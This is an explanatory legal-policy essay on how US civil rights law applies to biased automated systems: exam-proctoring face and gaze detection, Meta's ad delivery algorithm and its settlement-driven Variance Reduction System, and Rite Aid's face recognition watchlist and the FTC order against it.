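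The study covers only one version of one product and includes only 41 students with darker skin. One apparent cheat received 57 flags, and a single student with that many would raise the darker-skinned group's average by 1.4. But the statistical tests compared ranks, so a few extreme cases cannot explain the result. A more important limitation is that the researchers did not find out what instructors did with the reports. University records showed the software as supporting evidence in only three formal cheating cases, though instructors said informally that they and others often relied on it.

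In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) came to a similar conclusion by another method. They reverse-engineered four exam programs used in legal education, tested the face recognition model in the most common one, and found that it flagged some skin tones more readily than others.

### Eyes and movement

Gaze tracking can fail for different people than face detection does. Eye trackers usually estimate where someone is looking from the pupil and the light reflected by the cornea. Data quality depends on the eye's shape and colour, the angle of the head and how far the eye is open, and it varies with ethnicity. The software may therefore find a student's face easily but still flag the student more often for looking away. Laboratory trackers use special cameras and lighting, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a laptop webcam.

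Even a perfectly accurate gaze tracker would disadvantage some disabled students, because the behaviour it flags may be part of a disability. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) describes this problem for people who cannot look at a screen for long and for neurodivergent students who stim (make repetitive movements to calm themselves). It also describes a student who was removed from a test for using a zoom function that was an agreed adjustment for a disability.

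All the measurements above are from 2022 or earlier. Companies have changed their models since, and no comparable independent test of a current product seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. A student who sues now would need new evidence about the version her university used.

### *Sandoval* and the limits of a private lawsuit

Title VI is the obvious statute for a Black student to use, but *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) limits how she can use it. Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of offering its driving licence test only in English. The state agency received money from the US Departments of Justice and Transportation, whose regulations barred recipients from using "methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. Sandoval won in the lower courts without proving that Alabama intended to discriminate by national origin.

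The Supreme Court reversed those rulings by 5 votes to 4. Section 601 of Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, and individuals may sue under it. Section 602 requires federal agencies to issue rules that carry out the ban, and agencies issued the rules about effects under that section. The Court found nothing in Section 602 that gives individuals a right to sue, because it is directed at agencies and provides its own penalty, the loss of funds. The Court assumed that the rules were valid without deciding the point, but remarked that they were in "considerable tension" with its earlier cases.

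To win in court, the student must show that her university chose or kept the software at least partly because of its effect on Black students, as *Feeney* requires. The Louisville figures would not prove that, even if administrators had read them.

Title IX would not fill the gap. Courts generally apply the same limit to private suits under it, and the Louisville study found little difference between the sexes overall. The software treated dark-skinned women worst, but Title VI covers only their race and Title IX only their sex.

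For 25 years after *Sandoval*, the student could still complain for free to the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights, which could investigate unintended effects and ask the university to justify them. A university with results like Louisville's would have struggled to show that the flags catch cheats. It could have argued that students cheat less when they know software is monitoring them, an effect that a study of flags cannot measure. The office could then have asked whether a better detector or a human proctor would deter cheating equally well.

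In late 2024, the Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights issued *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which listed situations that could justify an investigation, including a school camera system that repeatedly mistook Black pupils for people on a watch list. Its disability examples included AI proctoring software, according to Special Education Action's *Office for Civil Rights Issues Guidance*. The department has since withdrawn the document.

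### The departments remove their rules

The Department of Justice (2025), which coordinates Title VI across the government, deleted the effects provisions from its own Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025. Other departments followed with nearly identical rules. The Department of Commerce did so in April 2026, the Department of the Interior (2026) on May 22, and the Department of Transportation (2026) on June 11. Both departments whose rules Sandoval had invoked, Justice and Transportation, have therefore repealed them. The Department of Education (2026) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced their versions on July 23. The HHS rule also matters to students, because many universities and medical schools receive HHS money.

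The departments' main reason is legal. Section 601 covers only intentional discrimination, and after *Loper Bright* a statute has a single best meaning, so in their view a rule against unintended effects extends the statute rather than carrying it out. They also repeat the executive order's argument about racial balancing and add that such balancing may violate the guarantee of equal protection. Finally, they cite confusion and cost. The Department of Justice described its own enforcement of the effects rules since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of any kind for the fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

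The textual argument is respectable, and the current Supreme Court might well accept it, but it is less settled than the departments suggest. The first such rule dates from December 1964, five months after Congress passed the Act, and in *Guardians v. Civil Service Commission* (1983) a majority of the justices accepted that agencies could issue such rules.

The argument about racial balancing is stronger for school discipline, where the Education Department had most prominently used its rule, than for exam software. A principal who fears an investigation could reduce the number of Black pupils suspended by punishing them more lightly than others for the same conduct. A university with a faulty face detector has no reason to treat students differently by race, because it can buy a detector that works on dark skin and use it on everyone.

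The Department of Education also said that the old provisions let "demographic data alone" prove a violation. This description omits the school's opportunity to show that its policy was educationally necessary.

Both the Justice Department and HHS say they will still consider statistics as evidence of intent. That could help a student if a university buys software that performs badly on Black students and the university gives a false reason for keeping it, but not in the ordinary case, where the university simply trusted the vendor.

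### Objections and lawsuits

Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the education rule in a joint statement (National Center for Youth Law, *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule*, 2026). Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned that school districts may keep a harmful policy if they know nobody will investigate it (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, Congresswoman Jennifer McClellan objected in a letter to the department, citing research which found that differences in behaviour do not fully explain why schools suspend and expel Black students more often (*McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights*, 2026). These objections mostly concern discipline, but Pillera's applies equally to exam software.

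The departments also skipped the usual period for public comment. The Justice Department relied on an exception for rules about grants, loans and contracts. That exception may be harder for the Education Department to use, because a separate education statute mostly limits it to the first round of grants under a new programme. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Nixon Peabody lawyers Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) thought a legal challenge was likely. None appears to have reached a court by December 2026. A win on procedural grounds might not last, because the department could ask for comments and then reissue the same rule.

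Parents and students filed an older lawsuit in March 2025 over cuts that they say left the Office for Civil Rights unable to process complaints. The National Center for Youth Law's *Carter v. U.S. Department of Education* listed the case as active in April 2026. The office also handles disability complaints. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (2026) describes one from Denver about the removal of Black boys with disabilities from classrooms. The office began investigating it in 2021, but progress stopped in 2025. State authorities received the same complaint, found violations and ordered new training.

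### Two students with the same software

A university's software might flag two students in the same exam. One is Black, and the software repeatedly fails to detect her face. The other has nystagmus, a condition that causes involuntary eye movements, and the gaze tracker repeatedly registers him as looking away.

He has a workable claim under two federal laws. Section 504 covers any university that takes federal money. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers public universities and most private ones, and it separately requires organisations that run licensing and admissions exams to make those exams accessible. He can ask for a reasonable change, such as an exam without gaze flags or with a human proctor. The university must agree unless the change would fundamentally alter the exam or impose an undue burden. If it refuses, he can ask a court to order the change, and he doesn't have to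 prove that anyone meant to harm disabled people.

The student usually has to disclose his condition and request an adjustment in advance, which is hard if he does not know what the software flags. An adjustment for him also leaves the software unchanged for everyone else. To win damages, he generally has to prove that the university knew his rights were likely to be violated and failed to act. In *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a stricter standard that some courts had applied to school pupils. Courts disagree about whether people can challenge a system's unintended effects on disabled people generally. The Ninth Circuit allowed blind students to bring such a challenge against a Los Angeles college district in 2021, while the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, had rejected such claims under Section 504 in 2019.

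The Black student has no equivalent right to an adjustment, because Title VI does not require a university to accommodate race. Claims under Section 1981 and the equal protection guarantee also require proof of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, concluded that the HHS rule and *Sandoval* together leave people with claims about unintended racial effects "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

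Her best remaining chance is state law, which the federal rules do not change. After *Sandoval*, Illinois passed the Civil Rights Act of 2003, which lets individuals sue state and local public bodies over methods of administration that have a discriminatory racial effect. Its wording is nearly the same as the deleted federal rule's. At a public university in Illinois, she could show a judge the Louisville study and fresh data on her own university's software. At a private college in a state without such a law, she would probably have to rely on the instructor who reviews the recording.

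## Meta's advertising system and the ads its settlement left out

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses one system to decide who sees every kind of ad, whether for a flat, a job, a loan, life insurance or a college course. US law specifically restricts discriminatory advertising of housing, jobs and credit, and Meta has changed its system for those three under legal pressure. People who miss other ads because of their age, sex or race have had to rely on state and local law, like the student whose face the exam software fails to detect.

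### Targeting and delivery

Two choices determine who sees an ad. The advertiser chooses a target audience, such as women aged 25 to 40 in Ohio. It can also give Meta a list of its customers, and Meta's Lookalike Audiences tool finds other users who resemble them. Advertisers often can't afford to reach everyone in the audience, so Meta's delivery algorithm chooses which members see the ad.

Whenever there is space for an ad on a user's screen, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each ad's score:

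total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click on an ad for a lumberjack job, and Meta predicts that a certain man has a 2% chance of clicking and a certain woman a 1% chance. Leaving the quality score aside, the ad is worth 2 cents in the auction for the man and 1 cent in the one for the woman. If a rival ad is worth 1.5 cents in both, the man sees the job ad and the woman sees the rival ad. A small difference in predicted interest can therefore keep the job ad from most women, even though the advertiser asked for both sexes.

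### An experiment with identical targeting

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ad delivery alone could divide an audience by race or sex. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. To compare ads with different content, they ran them at the same time, for the same audience and with the same budget, so that competition from other advertisers would affect them equally.

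Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build an audience of about 900,000 white voters from some parts of the state and 892,000 Black voters from others. They then inferred viewers' race from the locations that Facebook reported.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, using five different images for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. For housing ads, the share of Black users in the audience ranged from 51% to 72%.

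Users' reactions to the ads do not explain all of this. The researchers made some images 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square but software could still read the picture. When they targeted these ads at all US adults, the audience was about 60% male for images stereotypically of interest to men and about 45% male for images stereotypically of interest to women. Facebook was evidently classifying the images automatically and predicting who would like them.

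An ad's budget also affected who saw it. The audience for the same ad was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women. A small business's ad can therefore reach mostly men just because its budget is small.

The study shows that Facebook's own choices can produce these gaps, but it doesn't show how large the gaps are for a typical job or housing ad. Ali and colleagues tested a small set of ads, and their figures on race cover only Black and white voters in one state.

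### The settlements of 2019 and 2022

The first complaints were about ad targeting. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from seeing their ads. HUD filed an administrative complaint in August 2018, and the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued.

Facebook settled with the civil rights groups in March 2019. For housing, employment and credit ads, it stopped advertisers from targeting people by age, sex or postcode, and removed other options that described protected traits. It also replaced Lookalike Audiences for these ads with a modified version, Special Ad Audiences. Imana and colleagues describe a later outside audit that found this version still produced demographic bias.

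In the same month, HUD charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act. The charge covered ad delivery as well as targeting, and Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues released their results within weeks.

The Justice Department took over the case and filed its complaint on June 21, 2022, together with a settlement. It alleged disparate treatment, claiming that Meta had intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on those traits. It also alleged disparate impact. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a new system that would make delivery more even. Because the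 parties settled, no court decided whether the Act prohibits a platform from delivering housing ads unevenly when the advertiser's targeting is neutral.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The new system, which Meta launched for housing ads in January 2023, compares two groups. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of it that has seen this particular ad. The system measures the gap between them separately for sex and for race, using each group's share of ad impressions (an impression is one showing of an ad to one person):

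variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

A group's eligible share is its share of all ad impressions delivered to the eligible audience in those 30 days. If men and women each received half of those impressions, and an ad goes 90% to men, like the lumber ads above, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1|) = 0.4. Closing the gap would mean moving 40% of the ad's impressions from men to women.

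Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. As an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular users. In the lumberjack example, raising the bid for the woman from $1 to $1.60 would make the ad worth 1.6 cents, enough to beat the rival. The component that adjusts bids uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. It does not receive the user's race or sex.

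Meta's targets applied to housing ads as a group. Among those with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Nearly one in five of these ads could therefore exceed the 10% limit on race without breaching the settlement.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running pairs of identical ads, one with it and one without. It reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also criticise the targets, which count showing an ad ten times to one woman the same as showing it once to each of ten women. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets by concentrating on small advertisers. Meta could also close a gap by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to more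 women. The settlement permitted both, but the researchers' criticism isn't evidence that Meta did either. They also found that a simpler method based on splitting an ad's budget reached more people in every group for less money, so the higher cost was unnecessary.

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance every four months, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied and could not inspect the underlying data. Mitra Ebadolahi of Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and civil rights, described the system as still in use in July 2025 (Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

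Court supervision lasted until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. The settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system, and neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether it continued after that date. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's housing ads, but a private plaintiff seeking to enforce it would have to win the argument that the settlement avoided.

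### Which ads the remedies cover

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) covers only housing ads, because the case began with HUD and rested on the Fair Housing Act. The agreement defines housing ads to include ads for mortgages, home insurance and property appraisals. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta promised to extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

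| Kind of ad | 2019 limits on targeting | Variance Reduction System | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, mortgages, home insurance | Yes | Required until June 2026 | Fair Housing Act |
| Jobs | Yes | Voluntary | Title VII and the age statute |
| Loans and credit cards | Yes | Voluntary | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Life and car insurance | No | No | No specific statute |
| College courses | No | No | Titles VI and IX, which bind colleges that take federal money |

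Which ads the settlement covers depends more on the statutes than on how important the ads are. Meta had to reduce the variance of home insurance ads but not of car insurance ads, although the same company may sell both.

Some limit on which ads the remedies cover is sensible. Ali and colleagues also advertised lists of the year's best albums. The audience for the country music ad was 80% white, and the audience for the hip-hop ad was 13% white. The researchers accept that the relevance system could have been working as intended, and few people lose much by missing an ad for an album. Missing an ad for a job, an insurance policy or a degree can do far more harm, but the existing remedies cover only the job ad.

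### Liapes and the Unruh Act

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user, had no life insurance and wanted to see ads for it. One insurer had limited its ad to people aged 25 to 45, and another to men aged 30 to 49. In 2018, Facebook had agreed with Washington State's Attorney General not to exclude people from insurance ads because of traits including race, sexual orientation and disability, but the agreement omitted age and sex. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023), filed in Liapes's case by civil liberties and civil rights groups, points out that the changes made after earlier lawsuits left the same gap.

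Liapes sued in 2020 under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act. The Act entitles people to equal treatment in "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and courts apply it to online businesses. It names 14 kinds of discrimination, including by sex, race and religion, but courts treat that list as examples and have added age. The Act therefore covers more businesses and traits than Title II, which limits both to short lists. However, a plaintiff must prove intentional discrimination, unless the claim rests on a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act.

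The trial court dismissed the case because it considered Facebook's tools neutral, with at most a disproportionate effect on women and older people. In September 2023, an appeals court reversed that decision. The California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc* holds that a tool is not neutral if it expressly sorts people by age and sex. On the facts alleged, Facebook did this in three ways:

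- It required every advertiser to set an age range and a sex. The default included all adults, but its training materials encouraged advertisers to narrow the audience.
- It used age and sex to build Lookalike Audiences.
- Its delivery algorithm gave heavy weight to age and sex, even when the advertiser had excluded nobody.

Facebook argued that it only followed the advertisers' choices. The court answered that Facebook sent the ads itself and could have refused to send restricted ones. It also rejected the argument that matching ads to interested users is a legitimate business aim, because under the Unruh Act a business may not treat customers differently by sex to make more money. The court relied on an earlier ruling against a car wash that gave women a discount. It also allowed Liapes to claim that Facebook helped insurers discriminate, and to use statistics about skewed delivery as evidence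 of intent.

On this reasoning, a plaintiff can make her case by showing that a company's system used sex as an input and treated her worse as a result. She does not have to show that the company disliked women or wanted them to lose out. That makes the Unruh Act much more useful against AI than the intent requirement suggests, but mainly for traits the system records, such as the age and sex Facebook requires users to give. If a model has no field for race but learns to treat people differently through their interests or location, the company has a stronger argument that it is neutral. A company could also delete age and sex from its model and use correlated data to get similar results. The plaintiff would then be left trying to prove a disparate impact, which the Unruh Act does not prohibit.

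Eric Goldman, a law professor, calls the ruling "shocking" and thinks it could make ordinary ad targeting unlawful. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, he objects that the court treated publishing an ad like selling a product and ignored that life insurers routinely set prices by age and sex. His point about prices is serious, but an insurer that may charge a 48-year-old woman a different price does not need to hide the policy from her, and Liapes alleged that she qualified for the policies she never saw. California courts also allow distinctions by age, such as better savings rates for older people, when a strong public policy supports them, but Facebook had not made that argument.

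Facebook asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, supported the request in its *Amicus Letter Supporting Review in Liapes v. Facebook, Inc*. The appeals court had decided only that Liapes's allegations, if true, would violate the Act. No court appears to have ruled since on whether they are true.

### An audit of college ads

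In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) looked for racial differences in who was shown education ads, which the settlements had left out. For-profit colleges have a history of recruiting heavily among racial minorities. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at these colleges, compared with 14% at public colleges. The researchers suspected that Meta's algorithm had learned this pattern and would repeat it.

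The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they ran each pair of ads together, for audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. They inferred race from location, as in the 2019 study, and repeated each test with the locations reversed. The first ads used similar wording and showed only a campus or a logo.

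In all six tests, Black users made up a larger share of the people who saw the for-profit college's ad than of those who saw the public college's. The difference was statistically significant in five. The difference grew when the researchers used the colleges' own ads, which showed students' faces. In one test comparing Strayer University with Colorado State University, it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

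They then tested three private universities that had faced legal action over their marketing or recruitment. Black people made up 52% of those who saw DeVry University's ad, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

The paired design rules out explanations such as more Black users being online that day, since that would affect both ads. It does not show whether the algorithm responded to race itself or to something correlated with it, such as familiarity with a college's name. That distinction would matter a great deal under the Unruh Act but less in a disparate-impact case. The difference was also a moderate shift rather than exclusion, because many Black users did see the public colleges' ads.

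### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta on February 11, 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta racially discriminates in access to higher education by steering for-profit colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' ads disproportionately to white users. Brookings, a research institute, describes the lawsuit as the first about Meta's education ads and one of the few to focus only on ad delivery.

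Title VI would not help much here, because Meta does not obviously receive federal money and the Center would have to prove intent. The District's Human Rights Act does not depend on federal funding, and it allows disparate-impact claims, which do not require proof of intent. Its definition of a public accommodation includes anyone who provides a service to people in the District, even if they have no premises and charge nothing.

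The Center brought its claim under the District's consumer protection law, which lets public interest organisations sue on behalf of a group of consumers. This makes advertising claims more practical, because people do not know which ads they have missed. Liapes learned about hers only because someone told her.

Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2025. Meta had argued that the claim belonged under a clause about publishing discriminatory ads. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* rejects this because that clause covers ads indicating that a business will turn people away, which an ordinary college ad does not do. The Center alleges that personalised advertising is itself a service and that Meta provides it on unequal terms. Williams also found that the Center had identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and plausibly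 connected it to a racial disparity. She allowed a second claim that Meta misled users by saying it chose ads for relevance without disclosing that race played a part.

Meta can still argue at trial that predicting which ads people will click on justifies the disparity. It has also objected that the complaint gives no figures on how many Black users in the District received these ads. The North Carolina audit makes the allegation plausible but does not supply those figures. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing in September 2025.

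### Section 230 as a defence

In both cases, Meta also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, for example, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. Meta argued that advertisers had provided the insurance and college ads, so it could not be liable for them.

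The California court answered that Meta had helped create the unlawful part. It followed *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a flat-sharing website. That website made users state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to decide which listings people saw. Facebook likewise required users to give their age and sex, and it offered advertisers menus for excluding people on those grounds.

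That argument works less well for college ads, because no advertiser had chosen an audience by race. Williams instead held that Section 230 protects a company only from claims about harm that comes from the content itself. A for-profit college's ad contains nothing unlawful, and the Center objected only to Meta's choice of who should see it. It did not matter that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the ads.

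Williams's reasoning suits claims about delivery better, but it is easier to challenge because publishers do much of their work by choosing what to show to whom, and some courts have protected automated recommendations. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a website that recommended content based on what users had typed into blank boxes. Williams is a trial judge, so her order does not bind other courts, and she noted that neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had resolved the question.

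## Rite Aid's face recognition in shops

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters as they entered its shops. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sued the company over this on December 19, 2023, and announced a settlement the same day. The FTC did not sue under a civil rights statute, and most of the customers whom Rite Aid wrongly accused would have struggled to do so.

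### The watchlist and the alerts

The FTC's complaint (2023) describes a database of people whom Rite Aid suspected of crimes in its shops or whom the police were looking for. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the database grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Staff took pictures from security cameras or with their phones, and many were blurred or badly lit. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

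Cameras captured customers' faces as they came in, and software compared them with the list and gave each comparison a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction. They generally did not see the score, so a marginal match looked the same as a near-certain one. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

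Employees were supposed to call out the person's name first, but by July 2020 most entries had no full name, and many had no name at all. Employees received little or no training on false matches. They also often went beyond the instructions in the alert. When the instructions were only to observe a customer or offer help, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

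According to the complaint, staff followed innocent customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, and stopped them from buying medicines. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another shop, they called the police and told a Black woman to leave because of an alert for someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

### How often the software was wrong, and for whom

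Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software sent more than 5,000 alerts to shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops in five days. Another, made in the Bronx in May 2020, accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts over the next few months, and more than 99% of those came from shops in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of that entry's alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

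Nobody can calculate the overall error rate, because employees left about two-thirds of all alerts without a recorded outcome. The company had not tested the software before using it, and both vendors had disclaimed its accuracy.

The FTC found two patterns across neighbourhoods. The first was where Rite Aid used face recognition. White people were the largest group in the areas around about 80% of its shops, but around only about 40% of the shops with face recognition. Shops in other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system as shops in mainly white areas, where "mainly white" means that white people were the largest group. Rite Aid had given priority to "urban" areas and public transport routes. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone would have led to more false accusations in the areas that were not mainly white.

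The second pattern was in accuracy. An alert was significantly more likely to have a low confidence score if the shop was in an area where Black or Asian people were the largest group, or if the matched entry had a woman's name. Alerts with low scores were more often false. This evidence is indirect because it uses the neighbourhood instead of the customer's race, and the score instead of a confirmed mistake. The FTC's press release nevertheless stated outright that false matches were more likely in Black and Asian areas. The inference is reasonable, especially as many face recognition systems make more such errors on Black and Asian faces, but Rite Aid's records were not enough to confirm it.

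Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023). In a statement quoted by Chain Store Age, the company said it had used the technology in a "small group of stores" and stopped before the FTC began investigating. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of shops and stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. The two accounts of the timing are compatible, since Reuters published an investigation of the system in 2020. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

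### The ban and its conditions

The order barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them, and tell others who had received them to do the same. The order also set conditions for any other automated system that uses biometric data for security, and for face recognition after the ban. As the FTC explained to businesses, Rite Aid would have to:

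- have solid proof that the system was accurate before using it, and train the staff who operated it
- shut the system down if it had reason to believe that errors were putting customers at risk of harm
- tell people in writing when it added them to a list or acted against them because of an alert
- put up clear notices and run a proper complaints procedure

Rite Aid would also have to check whether any harm disproportionately affected people based on their race, ethnicity, sex, age or disability, "alone or in combination", according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The words "in combination" would cover a problem like the exam software's, which was worst for women with darker skin.

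The customers received nothing, and Rite Aid paid no fine, as Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC sued Rite Aid under allows injunctions but not repayment. Rite Aid was also bankrupt, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, long before the ban was due to end.

### Fifty innocent shoppers

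Suppose a chain like Rite Aid scans 10,000 white and 10,000 Black shoppers, and its software wrongly matches 0.1% of the white shoppers and 0.5% of the Black shoppers to someone on the list. Suppose also that ten shoppers in each group are on the list, that the software recognises nine of each ten, and that staff stop everyone it flags.

| | White shoppers | Black shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people stopped | 10 | 50 |
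| Listed people stopped | 9 | 9 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 15% |

A guard who trusts every alert equally will be wrong about half the time with white shoppers and more than five-sixths of the time with Black shoppers.

The length of the list matters as much as the quality of the software. If the list has 20,000 faces, a 0.1% rate means the chance of a false match with any one face is about 1 in 20 million. For the Black shoppers, it is 1 in 4 million. These rates are low, but the software makes 20,000 comparisons for each shopper. Halving the list would roughly halve the number of innocent people stopped, so Rite Aid's push for more entries made false accusations more likely.

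Title II of the Civil Rights Act would probably not help the 50. It covers lodging, eating places, petrol stations and places of entertainment, and it usually covers an ordinary shop only if the shop has something like a lunch counter. Many of Rite Aid's Californian shops sold ice cream from a counter, so a lawyer there could have argued that Title II covered them. Even if that argument succeeded, a shopper could get only a court order, not damages, and she would have to show that the shop was likely to stop her again. If the software had failed on women instead of Black people, Title II would not apply, because it does not prohibit sex discrimination.

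Section 1981 does cover shops, because a purchase is a contract. But courts generally require that the shop actually blocked a purchase, so a shopper whom staff followed or searched but then served may have no claim. A shopper must also prove that the shop intended to discriminate. In *General Building Contractors v. Pennsylvania* (1982), construction companies had hired workers through a union that excluded Black people. The Supreme Court held that the companies were not liable under Section 1981 unless they themselves meant to discriminate. A retailer that buys software without knowing that it works badly on Black faces is in a similar position.

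In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Court added that a plaintiff must show she would not have suffered the loss but for her race. This may be the easier requirement for the 50 to meet. At the white shoppers' error rate, the software would have flagged only 10 of them, so about 40 of the 50 stops result from the higher rate. Any one of them could argue that she would have had roughly an 80% chance of not being stopped if she were white. She would still lose without evidence of intent, which is more likely to come from the guards' conduct than from the software. If the guards ignored doubtful alerts for white customers but acted on them for Black customers, that would be ordinary intentional discrimination.

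The Americans with Disabilities Act lists shops and pharmacies among the businesses it covers, and it forbids ways of running a business that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people. If the software often mismatched people with facial paralysis or scarring, a shopper with such a condition could ask a court to order changes without having to prove that Rite Aid intended to discriminate, but other shoppers could not use the Act.

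A pharmacy is also unusual among shops because Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, pay for many of its prescriptions. A customer whom Rite Aid turned away before she collected her medicine might therefore have tried a claim under Title VI or Section 1557, which a clothing shop's customer could rarely do. She would probably have had to prove intent, and since *Cummings* she could not have recovered damages for humiliation.

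State and local laws fill part of the gap. All but five states (Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi, North Carolina and Texas) have general public accommodations laws, which usually cover shops and include sex as well as race. Many require intent, as California's Unruh Act generally does. New York City's human rights law does not require it, and New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that apply disparate impact to public accommodations. A Black customer thrown out of a Rite Aid in the Bronx because of the software could therefore have sued over its error rates alone, while one thrown out in Los Angeles would have had to show intentional discrimination.

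### Unfairness instead of discrimination

The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The first two parts were easy to meet on the facts alleged. Staff had searched customers, called the police on them and kept them from their medicines. Customers could not avoid the system because Rite Aid did not tell them about it and instructed employees to keep it secret. On the third part, the FTC only asserted in its complaint that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. It had a good argument, though, because using clearer pictures and removing bad entries would have prevented many false matches while still letting stores catch shoplifters.

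In its count on face recognition, the FTC accuses Rite Aid of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent false matches, which harmed the 10 white shoppers in the example as well as the 50 Black shoppers. The count itself does not mention race or sex. The racial pattern made the case more serious, but the FTC did not need it to win.

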